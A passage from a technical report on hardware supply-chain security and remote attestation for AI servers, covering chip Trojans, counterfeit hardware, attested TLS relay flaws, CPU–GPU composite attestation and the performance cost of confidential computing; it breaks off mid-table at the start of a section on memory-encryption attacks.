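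Better analysis therefore helps, but the original test did not use the hardest replacements. At 28 nm, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns. They found one such pair at 90 nm, one at 40 nm and none at 65 nm, although the closest pair at 65 nm was nearly identical. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes the 1 on unchanged. Sharper images of the same layer would not help much if the visible patterns really are the same.

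Such a swap can be enough for a serious attack. The researchers exchanged two inverters and buffers in the 28 nm design of a small open-source processor. The circuit that checks whether a program may access protected memory then always allowed access, so any program could have read the processor's keys. The researchers did not manufacture this chip. Its Trojan was always active, so a test that tried a forbidden access would have exposed it. A Trojan activated only by a rare trigger would be harder to find by testing, but would need more altered cells.

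Designers can defend against these swaps by avoiding the nine types of cell involved, so that an attacker has nothing to replace with a lookalike. At 28 nm, this increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. It does not stop an attacker who alters the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that ordinary electron-microscope images may not show.

Imaging an AI chip would be much harder. NVIDIA's H100 covers about 814 square millimetres, while the inspected part of the 28 nm chip covered just under one. At the same speed, one microscope would take about three and a half years to image an H100. The H100 also has far finer structures than any chip in the study.

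Imaging also destroys the chip, so an inspector can examine only a sample. That may be enough if the attacker altered the masks, the stencils a factory uses to make every chip of a design, because every chip would then have the Trojan. But if the attacker swapped one chip in a hundred after production, the inspector would have to destroy about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding a swapped one.

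### Counterfeits and swaps in transit

Most supply-chain fraud doesn't require hidden circuits. A seller can relabel a cheap chip as an expensive one, sell a used part as new, or swap components in a server on its way to the customer.

A certified device key protects well against the simplest of these. A fake chip without one cannot answer a challenge correctly, and a relabelled chip has a certificate for its real model. A used GPU is harder to recognise, because its key is genuine. The buyer might get a worn chip like the ones at ByteDance that first showed errors after about a year of service.

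Keys also give little protection against a swap of one genuine device for another unless the buyer knows which device to expect. The manufacturer can send a list of device identities separately from the shipment, and the buyer can compare it with the devices that arrive. This comparison does not reveal an added component that has no key, such as a probe on the board. The buyer can find that only by physical inspection.

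Device identities are only as reliable as the factory that issues them. CHIPS Alliance warns that someone between the chip and the manufacturer's signing system could submit a different key and obtain a genuine certificate for it. Equipment that loads secrets into chips could also give several chips the same secret or keep copies. Caliptra 2.1 reduces this risk by letting a chip generate its secret with its own random-number generator. It also protects the integrity of the certificate request, which version 1.0 did not fully do.

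Evidence about counterfeit AI hardware is thin. Osborne reported in November 2026 that counterfeit chips were entering global distribution channels, but public figures on how many are AI processors are hard to find. Smuggling is better documented. Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, reported that prosecutors had accused an executive of using false paperwork to send $300 million worth of NVIDIA AI servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The reported accusation does not involve fake servers, but if it is true, shipping papers alone are weak evidence of where a server has been.

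### Whether an open design helps

Customers can read all of Caliptra's published code, but they can't tell from it whether the manufacturer used that code in the chip they receive. CHIPS Alliance intends manufacturers to adopt the code unchanged, and the founding companies control who may use the Caliptra name, but customers have to trust the manufacturer to follow those rules. The specification doesn't cover the factory's part of the work, including physical design and testing after manufacture.

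Openness helps with mistakes and backdoors in the design itself. The 26 vulnerabilities in the NCC Group audit are only partial evidence, because a company can also hire auditors for a secret design. But outsiders can repeat a review of Caliptra, check that the fixes work and look for what the auditors missed. Engineers from Google, Microsoft and the non-profit company lowRISC have also worked on better tests for version 2.2, which can benefit every company that uses the block.

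Companies that share a design also share any bugs that remain in it. A serious flaw in the common ROM could affect CPUs, GPUs and storage devices from several manufacturers, and none of the manufacturers could fix it in chips already sold. With separate designs, a flaw would probably affect only one company's products. The shared design still seems better for most customers, because ordinary bugs are far more common than secret circuits and more reviewers are likely to find more of the bugs.

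Openness could also make physical inspection more practical. Photographing a whole GPU is infeasible, but Caliptra takes up about as much space as the areas that Puschner and colleagues photographed in one to two days each. Newer chips would need sharper images, and a clean result would cover only the root of trust, not the GPU's multipliers or memory controllers. The inspector would also need the block's exact layout, because the public code describes the logic but not the position of each cell. Only the manufacturer has that layout, and Caliptra's open-source licence does not require the manufacturer to share it.

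## How remote attestation turns a signed measurement into a decision

A chip with a sound root of trust can sign a record of the software it loaded. The hospital still has to decide whether to send patient data to that machine. Before it can decide, someone has to know what the signed record should contain, which software versions are still safe, and how old the record may be.

### The roles

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) divides this work into roles. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

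| Role | What it contributes | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Signed evidence about itself | The provider's AI server |
| Endorser | A statement that the attester can measure and sign reliably | The chip's manufacturer, through its certificates |
| Reference value provider | Known good measurements | The firmware's maker, and the publisher of the program that runs the model |
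| Verifier | A signed judgement on the evidence | An attestation service |
| Relying party | The final decision | The hospital's software, which sends or withholds the records |

One organisation can hold several roles, but some combinations defeat the purpose of attestation. Unmitigated Risk, a security engineer's blog, points out that a customer whose cloud provider both runs the machine and verifies its evidence is still trusting the provider. Intel sells a separate verification service, Trust Authority, that avoids this, but on a server with Intel processors, Intel is both endorser and verifier.

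The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "background-check" model, the hospital receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. In the "passport" model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to each customer. The passport model saves work when a server has many customers, but each customer relies on a judgement that the verifier made earlier.

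### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the hospital uses the background-check model.

1. The verifier picks a nonce, and the hospital passes it to the server. This prevents the operator from replaying evidence from before a break-in. Keylime, an open-source attestation tool, once had a fixed nonce in its code. According to Vulners' *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*, an attacker with administrator rights on a monitored machine could exploit this.
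2. The server's root of trust signs the nonce together with the measurements. The signature prevents anyone along the way, including the host's operating system, from editing the evidence.
3. The verifier checks the certificates from the signing key up to the manufacturer's root key. A counterfeit chip, or a program imitating a chip, fails here.
4. The verifier checks whether anyone has revoked a certificate in the chain. This stops a thief with a copied key, but only after somebody has noticed the theft.
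5. The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values, which exposes altered or unknown software.
6. The verifier applies its policy, a set of rules such as "firmware 4.3 or later, with debugging off". This excludes genuine machines that are unsuitable. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, and not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.
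7. The verifier signs a result with an expiry time. The signature prevents anyone from forging a pass, and the expiry time prevents the server from using an old pass indefinitely.
8. The hospital's software checks the result against its own rules, then sends the records or refuses. If nothing depends on the result, as when a verifier merely writes it to a log that nobody reads, Trusted Computing Group says attestation has no effect on security.

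The hospital needs only the verifier's public key, while the verifier deals with all the manufacturers. This makes the verifier a good target, because an intruder who can edit its policy or reference values can get any genuine machine approved, whatever software it runs.

### A true report about a bad machine

Suppose firmware 4.3 fixes a flaw in 4.2 that let the host's administrator read protected memory. The hospital asks four servers for evidence.

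| Server | Signature and certificates | Measurement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid | Matches version 4.3 | Send the records |
| B | Valid | Matches version 4.2 | Refuse |
| C | Valid | Matches no published version | Refuse |
| D | Invalid | Matches version 4.3 | Refuse |

Only the rule about versions excludes server B. The machine is genuine, its report is true, and its measurement matches a value that the manufacturer published, because 4.2 was once the current version.

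Somebody has to keep the version rule up to date. Unmitigated Risk cites 2022 research that found vulnerable machines using Intel's SGX, an early type of TEE, still had "trusted" status months after researchers disclosed the flaws. Such delays may be partly because a strict rule is expensive. Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be rejected, and that large AI supercomputers need almost every component working.

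### Who publishes the good measurements

The comparison in step 5 assumes the verifier has a list of good measurements. For ordinary servers, the verifier often has to make its own list. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* observes that no public database of known good TPM measurements has ever existed, although nearly every enterprise server has a TPM, the security chip that holds the start-up registers. Standards exist for publishing these measurements, but most manufacturers do not publish theirs.

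Updates make the list of valid values grow quickly. A register combines the hashes of several components, so each combination of versions gives a different value. Unmitigated Risk gives the example of a fleet with three firmware versions, two boot loaders, four kernels (the core of the operating system) and three versions of the small file system that Linux uses during start-up. One hardware model has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations, and five models have 360. If each model gets a fourth firmware version, the total rises to 480.

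The order of the measurements also changes the result, and servers do not always start their components in the same order. Five drivers that can load in any order could give 120 different values for identical software. Outsiders cannot interpret some measurements. The log entry for a piece of firmware often contains only a memory address and a size, and Dell adds configuration data in a format it has not documented.

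The stable values that companies do provide don't cover everything. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* lists values for each release of the company's system software, but only for registers that are the same on every machine. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, two registers that usually cover the earliest start-up code hold constant values on AWS virtual machines, so that AWS can update that code safely. Customers never have to change their reference values for these registers, but they can't use the registers to tell which version of the code ran.

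For these reasons, Unmitigated Risk concludes that the infrastructure for attestation "does not work at scale". It cites a 2025 survey by the research firm IDC in which 84% of IT leaders called validating attestation their top challenge in adopting confidential computing. The survey shows only that validating attestation is hard, which is a weaker claim.

Verifiers can avoid much of the multiplication by checking the log against the signed register and then judging each entry separately, instead of judging the final register value. In the example above, a verifier needs 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 approved entries for one model instead of 72 combinations. If five models need different firmware but share everything else, it needs 24 entries instead of 360. The attestation services of Google, Microsoft and Intel all check properties of the log. They still have to be careful, because the hash does not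 cover the text that describes each entry, so an attacker can relabel an entry without changing the register.

A publisher can list the measurements of a release in a signed file, called a manifest, so that customers do not each have to measure good machines themselves. The IETF is developing a common format for these files, called CoRIM. The verifier stores the publisher's public key and can accept a new release as soon as its manifest arrives. Anyone who steals the publisher's private key can get malicious software accepted by signing a manifest for it.

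A public log of releases makes such a theft, or a dishonest publisher, easier to detect. Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI models, in a public log, and its customers' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log. Trusted Computing Group notes that publication prevents an operator from deploying a malicious build and hiding it afterwards, but does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the software.

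Reproducible builds connect the measurement to source code. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. An auditor can then read the source, compile it and calculate the reference value independently. Without a reproducible build, the auditor has to trust the publisher's claim that the measured file came from the published source.

Smaller software images also make measurements easier to verify. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines with no permanent storage or network access. Each starts from one image and produces one predictable measurement, so the verifier can look for an exact match.

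The critics are largely right about general-purpose servers with firmware from many companies. The remedies work best when one company controls the whole image, as the provider of an AI model can, though that image still runs on other companies' firmware. Unmitigated Risk argues that the most useful single change would be for server makers to publish signed measurements with every firmware release.

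### The gap between measurement and use

Suppose the server started 40 days ago and answers the hospital's nonce within two seconds. The nonce shows that the chip signed the evidence during those two seconds, but the measurements in it are still 40 days old. Birkholz and colleagues give a way to limit the age of a measurement:

age ≤ (time of result − time of nonce) + (time of signing − time of measurement)

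The first difference comes from the verifier's clock and the second from the server's, so the clocks do not have to agree. Here the limit is two seconds plus 40 days. The verifier has to trust the server to report the server's difference correctly, which is a problem for many TEEs because their only clock is outside the protected area.

Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues (2025) describe attestation as a way to verify the *initial* state of a workload. If an intruder later alters the running program, the start-up measurement stays the same. Requesting new evidence every hour would reveal a restart with different software and let the verifier apply new rules and revocations, but it would reveal the intruder's change only if something on the server also measured the program again.

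A decision can also become outdated while it is still valid. Suppose the verifier signs a result at 10:00 that is valid for an hour, and at 10:05 its operator learns of a serious flaw and tightens the policy. A hospital that relies on the stored result will keep sending records until 11:00. Results that last five minutes would shorten the delay but require twelve times as many checks. Birkholz and colleagues accept that a machine or a policy can always change just after a check, and aim only to make the delay acceptably short.

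If the hospital checks the result only when it opens a connection, it may keep using a long connection after the result has expired. When the result expires, the hospital's software should require new evidence or close the connection.

### Evidence from another machine

All these checks can succeed while the hospital is connected to the wrong computer. In a relay attack, an attacker intercepts the hospital's connection, forwards the nonce to a genuine, fully updated server, and passes that server's evidence back to the hospital. The signature, certificates, measurements and nonce are all correct, so the hospital encrypts its patient records for the attacker's machine.

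To prevent it, the evidence has to contain something specific to this connection. Most secure connections on the internet use a protocol called TLS. In its opening exchange, the handshake, the server proves its identity and the two sides agree on a shared secret, from which they derive their encryption keys. Attested TLS adds evidence about the server's software. Several systems put this evidence inside the handshake, so that the client can check both the server's identity and the evidence before it sends any data.

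*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analyzes seven ways to tie evidence to a connection during the handshake. The analysis used ProVerif, a program that looks for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. None of the seven prevented relay attacks.

| What the evidence contains | Where designers used it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | An earlier Meta design |
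| A separate attestation nonce from the client | |
| An "early exporter", a value that TLS derives at the start of the handshake | |
| The server's temporary public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | A draft standard submitted to the IETF |

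A nonce alone fails because the attacker can forward it, as in the example. The early exporter does not help either, because it contains no shared secret in the ordinary type of handshake that the team modelled.

Tying the signed report to the server's public key makes a relay attack harder. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina describe how their own product, Cocos AI, does this for AI workloads in confidential virtual machines. For each connection, the server generates a temporary key pair, hashes the public key together with the client's nonce, and has the processor sign a report containing that hash. An attacker who relays the report also needs the temporary private key to complete the handshake, so the protocol's security depends on that key never leaving the TEE.

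Sources disagree about how easily an attacker could get the key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* describes the attack as requiring physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. Sardar (2026) adds that a bug in the server's code could leak the key, and that another system may hold a copy if it supplied the key to the server. Weak random numbers could also make the key predictable. For Cocos AI, then, attestation gives no additional protection once the key has leaked, but the flaw does not let in every network attacker.

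A better design would put a value derived from the connection's shared secret into the evidence. Suppose the hospital and the attacker share the secret 41, while the attacker and the genuine server share 86. The genuine server's evidence would contain a hash of 86, but the hospital would expect a hash of 41 and reject the evidence. This would happen even if the attacker had stolen the temporary private key.

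### Affected systems and repairs

The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable, on both AMD and Intel processors. The researchers told the vendor in October 2025, and the public record appeared in March 2026.

Sardar and colleagues found the same weakness in several other systems. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast in July 2026. That month, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its implementation, and the draft standard's proposers withdrew it. In September, Privasys, another affected company, moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. At that time, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's Private Processing vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental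 flaw* (2026) links Private Processing to WhatsApp.

The security company Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the audit did not use formal methods, the kind of mathematical analysis that ProVerif performs. Even when such analysis shows that a protocol is correct, its implementation can be faulty. In August 2026, for example, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept evidence from AMD machines even when the field that ties the evidence to the connection was empty.

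One repair keeps the evidence inside the handshake but changes CertificateVerify, the message in which the server proves that it holds its private key. The change ties the evidence to the key that protects the client's handshake messages, but not to the keys that later encrypt the patient records. Sardar and colleagues think that tying the evidence to those later keys may be impossible within the handshake alone. Miladinovic and colleagues planned to adopt the repair for Cocos AI.

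They recommend attestation after the handshake instead. By then both sides have the connection's secrets, and TLS has a standard way to derive a value from them for use in the evidence. The connection opens before the client has checked the server, so the hospital's software has to hold back the records until the check succeeds. That seems a minor disadvantage, especially since a long connection needs repeated attestation anyway.

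Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the research exposes one bad way of connecting attestation to a network and does not show that confidential computing is broken. Anjuna sells a competing design, but the distinction is sound because the attack does not forge signatures or falsify measurements. A customer of an affected system could still send its data to the wrong machine.

The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard for attested TLS. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, limits the work to TLS 1.3 and calls for formal analysis alongside the design. As of October 2026, IETF records showed the group had adopted only a draft on security goals and use cases. Proposals for attestation during and after the handshake were both still individual submissions.

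Sardar has a stake in that choice, since IETF's *SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) Working Group Agenda* lists him as a presenter of the design for attestation after the handshake. However, his team has published its ProVerif models and reports that several IETF participants have reproduced the results. The charter also supports his side by forbidding changes to existing TLS messages, which appears to rule out the repair that alters CertificateVerify.

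## Attesting an AI server with CPUs and GPUs

The hospital's records enter an AI server through the CPU, but the model runs on the GPUs, so the hospital needs evidence about both.

### Confidential virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors

Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In both, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's private memory with a key that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold.

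Encryption alone would not stop a malicious hypervisor from restoring old data. Suppose the hospital deletes a dismissed employee from an access list in memory. The hypervisor could save the encrypted list before the deletion and write it back afterwards. The processor would decrypt the old list correctly, and the employee would have access again.

Both companies' processors therefore also track who owns each page, a block of memory that is usually four kilobytes. AMD's processor keeps a table of owners and blocks the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's private pages. The virtual machine also confirms each page before using it, so it can detect a later swap. On Intel processors, a small program called the TDX module keeps these records. It runs in a mode that the hypervisor cannot enter, and the hypervisor can add or move a page only by calling the module.

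The TDX module, or a separate security processor on AMD's chip, hashes the first pages of a new virtual machine as the hypervisor loads them. This hash is the launch measurement. Those pages often contain only the virtual machine's firmware, which then has to measure the operating system and everything after it. TDX has four extra registers for these later measurements. SEV-SNP has none, so its users often run a software TPM inside the protected machine.

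AMD's security processor signs the finished report itself. TDX needs one more step, as *EnclaveX* explains. The virtual machine gets an unsigned report from the TDX module and passes it to the quoting enclave, a separate protected program on the host, which signs it.

A confidential virtual machine protects data from the host but not from people with legitimate access to the virtual machine. Many cloud customers manage their software with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. *EnclaveX* addresses this with a module in the guest operating system that measures the AI program. A key service releases the decryption keys only to that program, and the module blocks memory dumps.

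### The end of SGX

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a chosen part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. The enclave does not have to trust even the operating system around it. On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX from future server processors and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Diamond Rapids, the last generation with SGX, is due in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 ‘Diamond Rapids’ CPUs officially launching in 2027*. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

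The main problem with SGX was that developers had to divide their programs into protected and unprotected parts, whereas TDX runs existing software largely unchanged, according to the Russian news report *Конец эпохи SGX* (Antipov, 2026). Microsoft, Google, IBM and Alibaba already offer cloud services based on TDX.

The disadvantage of a confidential virtual machine is its larger trusted computing base. An enclave might contain only the code that handles a key, while a confidential virtual machine includes a whole operating system, and a flaw anywhere in it could expose the key. Organisations that use SGX to verify one small component will have to redesign their systems. TDX's quoting enclave is itself an SGX enclave, so processors after Diamond Rapids will presumably need another way to sign TDX evidence.

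### NVIDIA's confidential mode

TDX and SEV-SNP protect the CPU's memory, but the host can read the hospital's records on an ordinary GPU or on their way to it. The CPU's launch measurement also does not cover the GPU's firmware.

NVIDIA's GPUs can start in a confidential mode that blocks the host from protected memory and encrypts traffic to and from the GPU. Sources differ on how the memory itself is protected. *EnclaveX* describes it as isolated, meaning that the GPU refuses requests for it that arrive over PCIe. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the data in GPU memory as encrypted too, but its list of encrypted paths covers only the links and the command channel. The difference matters mainly if an attacker can open the GPU's package, because isolation would not stop them from reading the memory chips directly.

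The GPU produces its attestation evidence through SPDM, a standard protocol that lets components inside a server identify themselves, report measurements and agree on encryption keys.

1. At the factory, NVIDIA fuses a private identity key into the GPU. Software, firmware and the host never see it, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.
2. Each time the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from measurements of itself and signs the public half with the identity key.
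3. A program in the confidential virtual machine sends a nonce. The driver passes the request to the GPU over SPDM, and the GPU returns its measurements and the nonce, signed with the attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the certificates up to NVIDIA's root key and asks an online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's built-in start-up firmware) and downloads a reference integrity manifest for each. This is NVIDIA's signed list of good measurements, and the verifier compares the GPU's measurements with it.
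6. The verifier also reports whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging features are off, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists both among the fields in the result.

Customers can run the verifier themselves or use NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result. NVIDIA runs this service inside an attested enclave and collects IP addresses and the unique identities of the GPUs that customers check. A local verifier still gets the manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA. Either way, the company that made the GPU also decides which firmware is good and which certificates are valid.

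Revocation is especially important here because certificate expiry would not stop someone from using a stolen key. In a sample result published by Intel (2026), the GPU's certificates expire on 31 December 9999.

### What the measurements leave out

The phrase "driver measurements" in NVIDIA's documentation is misleading. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified driver. According to a reply, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU.

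This gap is serious because the driver helps set up the encrypted connection to the GPU, so a malicious driver could leak the keys. The CPU's evidence has to cover the driver instead. A virtual machine can do this by measuring files as it loads them, or by checking its whole disk against a measured hash.

| Component | Evidence that can cover it |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine's firmware | CPU launch measurement |
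| Operating system and NVIDIA driver | CPU evidence, if earlier software measured them |
| Model-serving program and weights | CPU evidence, if the virtual machine measured them |
| GPU's VBIOS, fuses and loaded firmware | GPU evidence |
| Programs the GPU runs after start-up | Neither kind of evidence by default |
| Correctness of the GPU's arithmetic | Neither |

### Tying the two reports together

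Suppose the hospital accepts one report from a CPU and another from a GPU without checking that the two processors work together. The operator runs the approved virtual machine on server 1 but gives it a GPU with confidential mode off. The operator then forwards the hospital's nonce to a fully updated GPU in server 2 to get a good GPU report. Both reports pass, but the host can read the patient records in server 1's GPU. This is a relay attack like the one against attested TLS, but it targets the link between the CPU and GPU.

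Composite attestation covers the CPU and GPUs in one procedure. In Intel's version, software in the virtual machine collects evidence from both and sends it to Intel Trust Authority. Trust Authority checks the CPU evidence (a TDX quote) itself, usually forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and puts both results in one signed token. Intel advises against relying on GPU-only attestation, because the confidential virtual machine has to establish trust in the GPU and control the data sent to it.

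To prevent the substitution, the measured software in the virtual machine has to set up an encrypted session with a GPU, check that same GPU's evidence, and send data only through that session. Putting two results in the same token is not enough by itself. A GPU in server 2 could sign the nonce, but the GPU in server 1 would not have the session keys. A modified driver could still collect evidence from one GPU and use another, so the hospital also needs CPU evidence that covers the driver.

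The virtual machine can strengthen the link by placing a hash of the GPU's report in the CPU's signed report, where both TDX and SEV-SNP leave 64 bytes for such data. The hospital can then see which GPU report this virtual machine collected, though it still has to trust the virtual machine's software to use that GPU.

An operator could also leave a GPU out of the attestation request. Intel's token contains one overall pass or fail for all the GPUs in the request, so seven good reports would produce a pass even if the server had an eighth GPU in ordinary mode. The verifier's policy should check the number and identities of the GPUs, or the measured software should use only GPUs that it has attested.

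Using two verifiers also makes the service less reliable. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token at all, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. The local verifier removes part of this dependence.

### What the protection costs

In the Blackwell benchmark, Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured the slowdown from TDX and GPU protection on one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran the same models from the same disks with both protections on, then with both off. The inference figures below show the drop in output per second, and the training figures show the added time per step.

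| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified serving software | 1 | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in bfloat16 | 8 | 13% |
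| Training the same model in an 8-bit format | 8 | 24% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% |

Protection slowed communication, starting with the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU, but not the GPUs' arithmetic. Submitting each batch of work took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In one test with a small model, an extra 12.3 microseconds on each of about 185 submissions raised the time to generate the next token for eight requests from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, which cut output by a third. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of operations and submitting it all at once, which reduced the slowdown in a synthetic test from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

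Standard serving software also copies each token back to the CPU while the GPU calculates the next one. In confidential mode, this copy made the GPU wait, which caused most of the 34–39% loss for Qwen3-8B. Moving the copy to a separate worker largely removed the loss, but the common serving programs did not include this change by default at the time of the study.

The remaining slowdown on several GPUs comes mainly from encrypting NVLink. In a standard test that combines data from four GPUs, the transfer rate fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid call this a 10% loss, but their figures give 16%. Training slows down more than answering requests because it exchanges much more data between GPUs. If the 13% slowdown held for a whole run, 30 days of training would take almost 34 days.

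PCIe encryption slows transfers considerably but usually has little effect on inference. Transfers ran at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 without protection. At those speeds, loading 75 gigabytes of weights would take about 8 to 21 seconds instead of 1.5, but the weights then stay on the GPU. The delay comes partly from copying data through an intermediate buffer. Newer standards let a confidential virtual machine exchange data with a device directly. Intel's Xeon 6 processors support this under the name TDX Connect. NVIDIA planned to support it on Blackwell, but the software that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet offer it.

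NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal inference performance. Its own tests used Qwen3.5-397B on a newer system, the HGX B300, with modified serving software. Output fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, and was at least 98% of normal in two of the 14 tests. The average was about 96%, which broadly agrees with the Blackwell benchmark. The claim is fair for large models on well-configured servers, but customers shouldn't expect 98% everywhere.

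*EnclaveX* reports a much worse result on an older H200 GPU, where an 8-billion-parameter model produced 35% to 63% less output. The loss was largest when the model handled one request at a time. Small models finish each step quickly, so the fixed time needed to submit work is a larger share of the total. A provider that offers a small model on unmodified software might therefore need at least 50% more GPUs to offer the same service confidentially.

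### From eight GPUs to thousands

NVIDIA's confidential mode now supports multiple GPUs, although older descriptions often say it supports only one. Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight Hopper or Blackwell GPUs in one request, and NVIDIA supports encrypted NVLink between eight Blackwell GPUs. Parts of the official documentation are also out of date. *GPU Claims* describes the architecture check as passing for Ampere or Hopper, but Intel's sample result shows Blackwell GPUs passing it.

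Eight GPUs are enough to serve many large models, including the 397-billion-parameter one in NVIDIA's test, so the hospital's provider could probably work within this limit. But Meta used about 16,000 GPUs to train Llama 3. Attesting that many at eight per request would take 2,000 composite attestations, and the operator would also have to protect the network between the servers.

The network between servers is the harder problem. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through network cards that read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, so data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU, using the slow encrypted path at both ends. The same restriction makes it harder to use one group of GPUs to read prompts and another to write answers, as some providers do.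 The benchmark did not measure the slowdown between servers, so its 11–13% figure is a poor guide to how much confidential mode would slow a large training run.

NVIDIA has announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system will extend confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs. This would let customers run much larger models inside one protected group, but a job on 16,000 GPUs would still need more than 200 racks and protected links between them.

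Accelerators from companies other than NVIDIA are further from a common standard. *EnclaveX* notes that Graphcore has also built TEE features into its AI chips. Google has announced a private AI service that runs on its TPUs, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses Apple's own chips. A customer can't assume that attestation evidence from one company's chip covers the same things as evidence from another's.

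### Attesting a program while it runs

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up. It therefore adds no delay to each request, but an attacker could take over a program after it has passed attestation. GPU programs can have the same memory errors as CPU programs. For example, a program that writes past the end of an array can overwrite a function's return address, and an attacker who chooses the new address can make the GPU run different code.

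In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built a system that reports the path a program takes as it runs. Before deployment, the verifier maps the permitted jumps between blocks of code. The system then adds a small recording routine to each block, or only to each function. The verifier compares the recorded path with the map. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, but groups of 32 normally execute the same instruction, so one thread can record the path for its whole group.

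The system also records where the CPU program started each GPU program, and with what settings. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of a robot with two approved models. An attacker replaces the obstacle detector with the other model, which is meant for a different task and reports "no obstacle" for most images. Both models have approved hashes and follow permitted paths, so separate checks of the CPU and GPU would pass. A rule that only the obstacle detector may run at that point would detect the swap.

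The team tested WarpGuard on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. They reproduced an attack that overwrote a return address, and the verifier detected the forbidden jump. The evidence that WarpGuard detects the other attacks is weaker. The prototype did not verify the CPU's path, and a person had to compare the GPU launches with the rules. The team also argued that WarpGuard would catch a swapped program, but they did not test such an attack.

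Eight AI models took 1.9 to 6.9 times as long to run when only function calls were recorded, and 15.5 to 120 times as long when every block was. Most of the delay in the team's other benchmarks came from the tools that insert the recording code, so hardware support could help. But even with the smallest slowdown, a provider would need nearly twice as many GPUs, compared with a few per cent more for a well-configured confidential server.

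WarpGuard also depends on a trusted operating system and GPU driver, and it keeps its records in GPU memory, where a compromised program might alter them before the CPU collects them. It checks which instructions the GPU runs and in what order, but not the values they compute. Changing the model's weights would normally leave the instructions and their order the same, so the verifier would not detect it. It would also miss most errors from a faulty multiplier for the same reason.

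## Attacks that forge attestation or defeat memory protection

The hospital can rely on an attestation report only if nobody has copied its signing key and the processor's protected memory holds what the trusted firmware last wrote there. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers broke both conditions on current server processors. Some attacks needed physical access and parts that cost less than $200, while others needed only control of the host's software.

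### Encryption that repeats itself

Server processors with TDX, SEV-SNP or the server version of SGX encrypt memory deterministically. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted value (ciphertext) is the same both times. A scheme that mixes in a counter that increases with every write gives a different ciphertext each time.

| Write to one address | Value | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a counter |
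|---|---|---|---|
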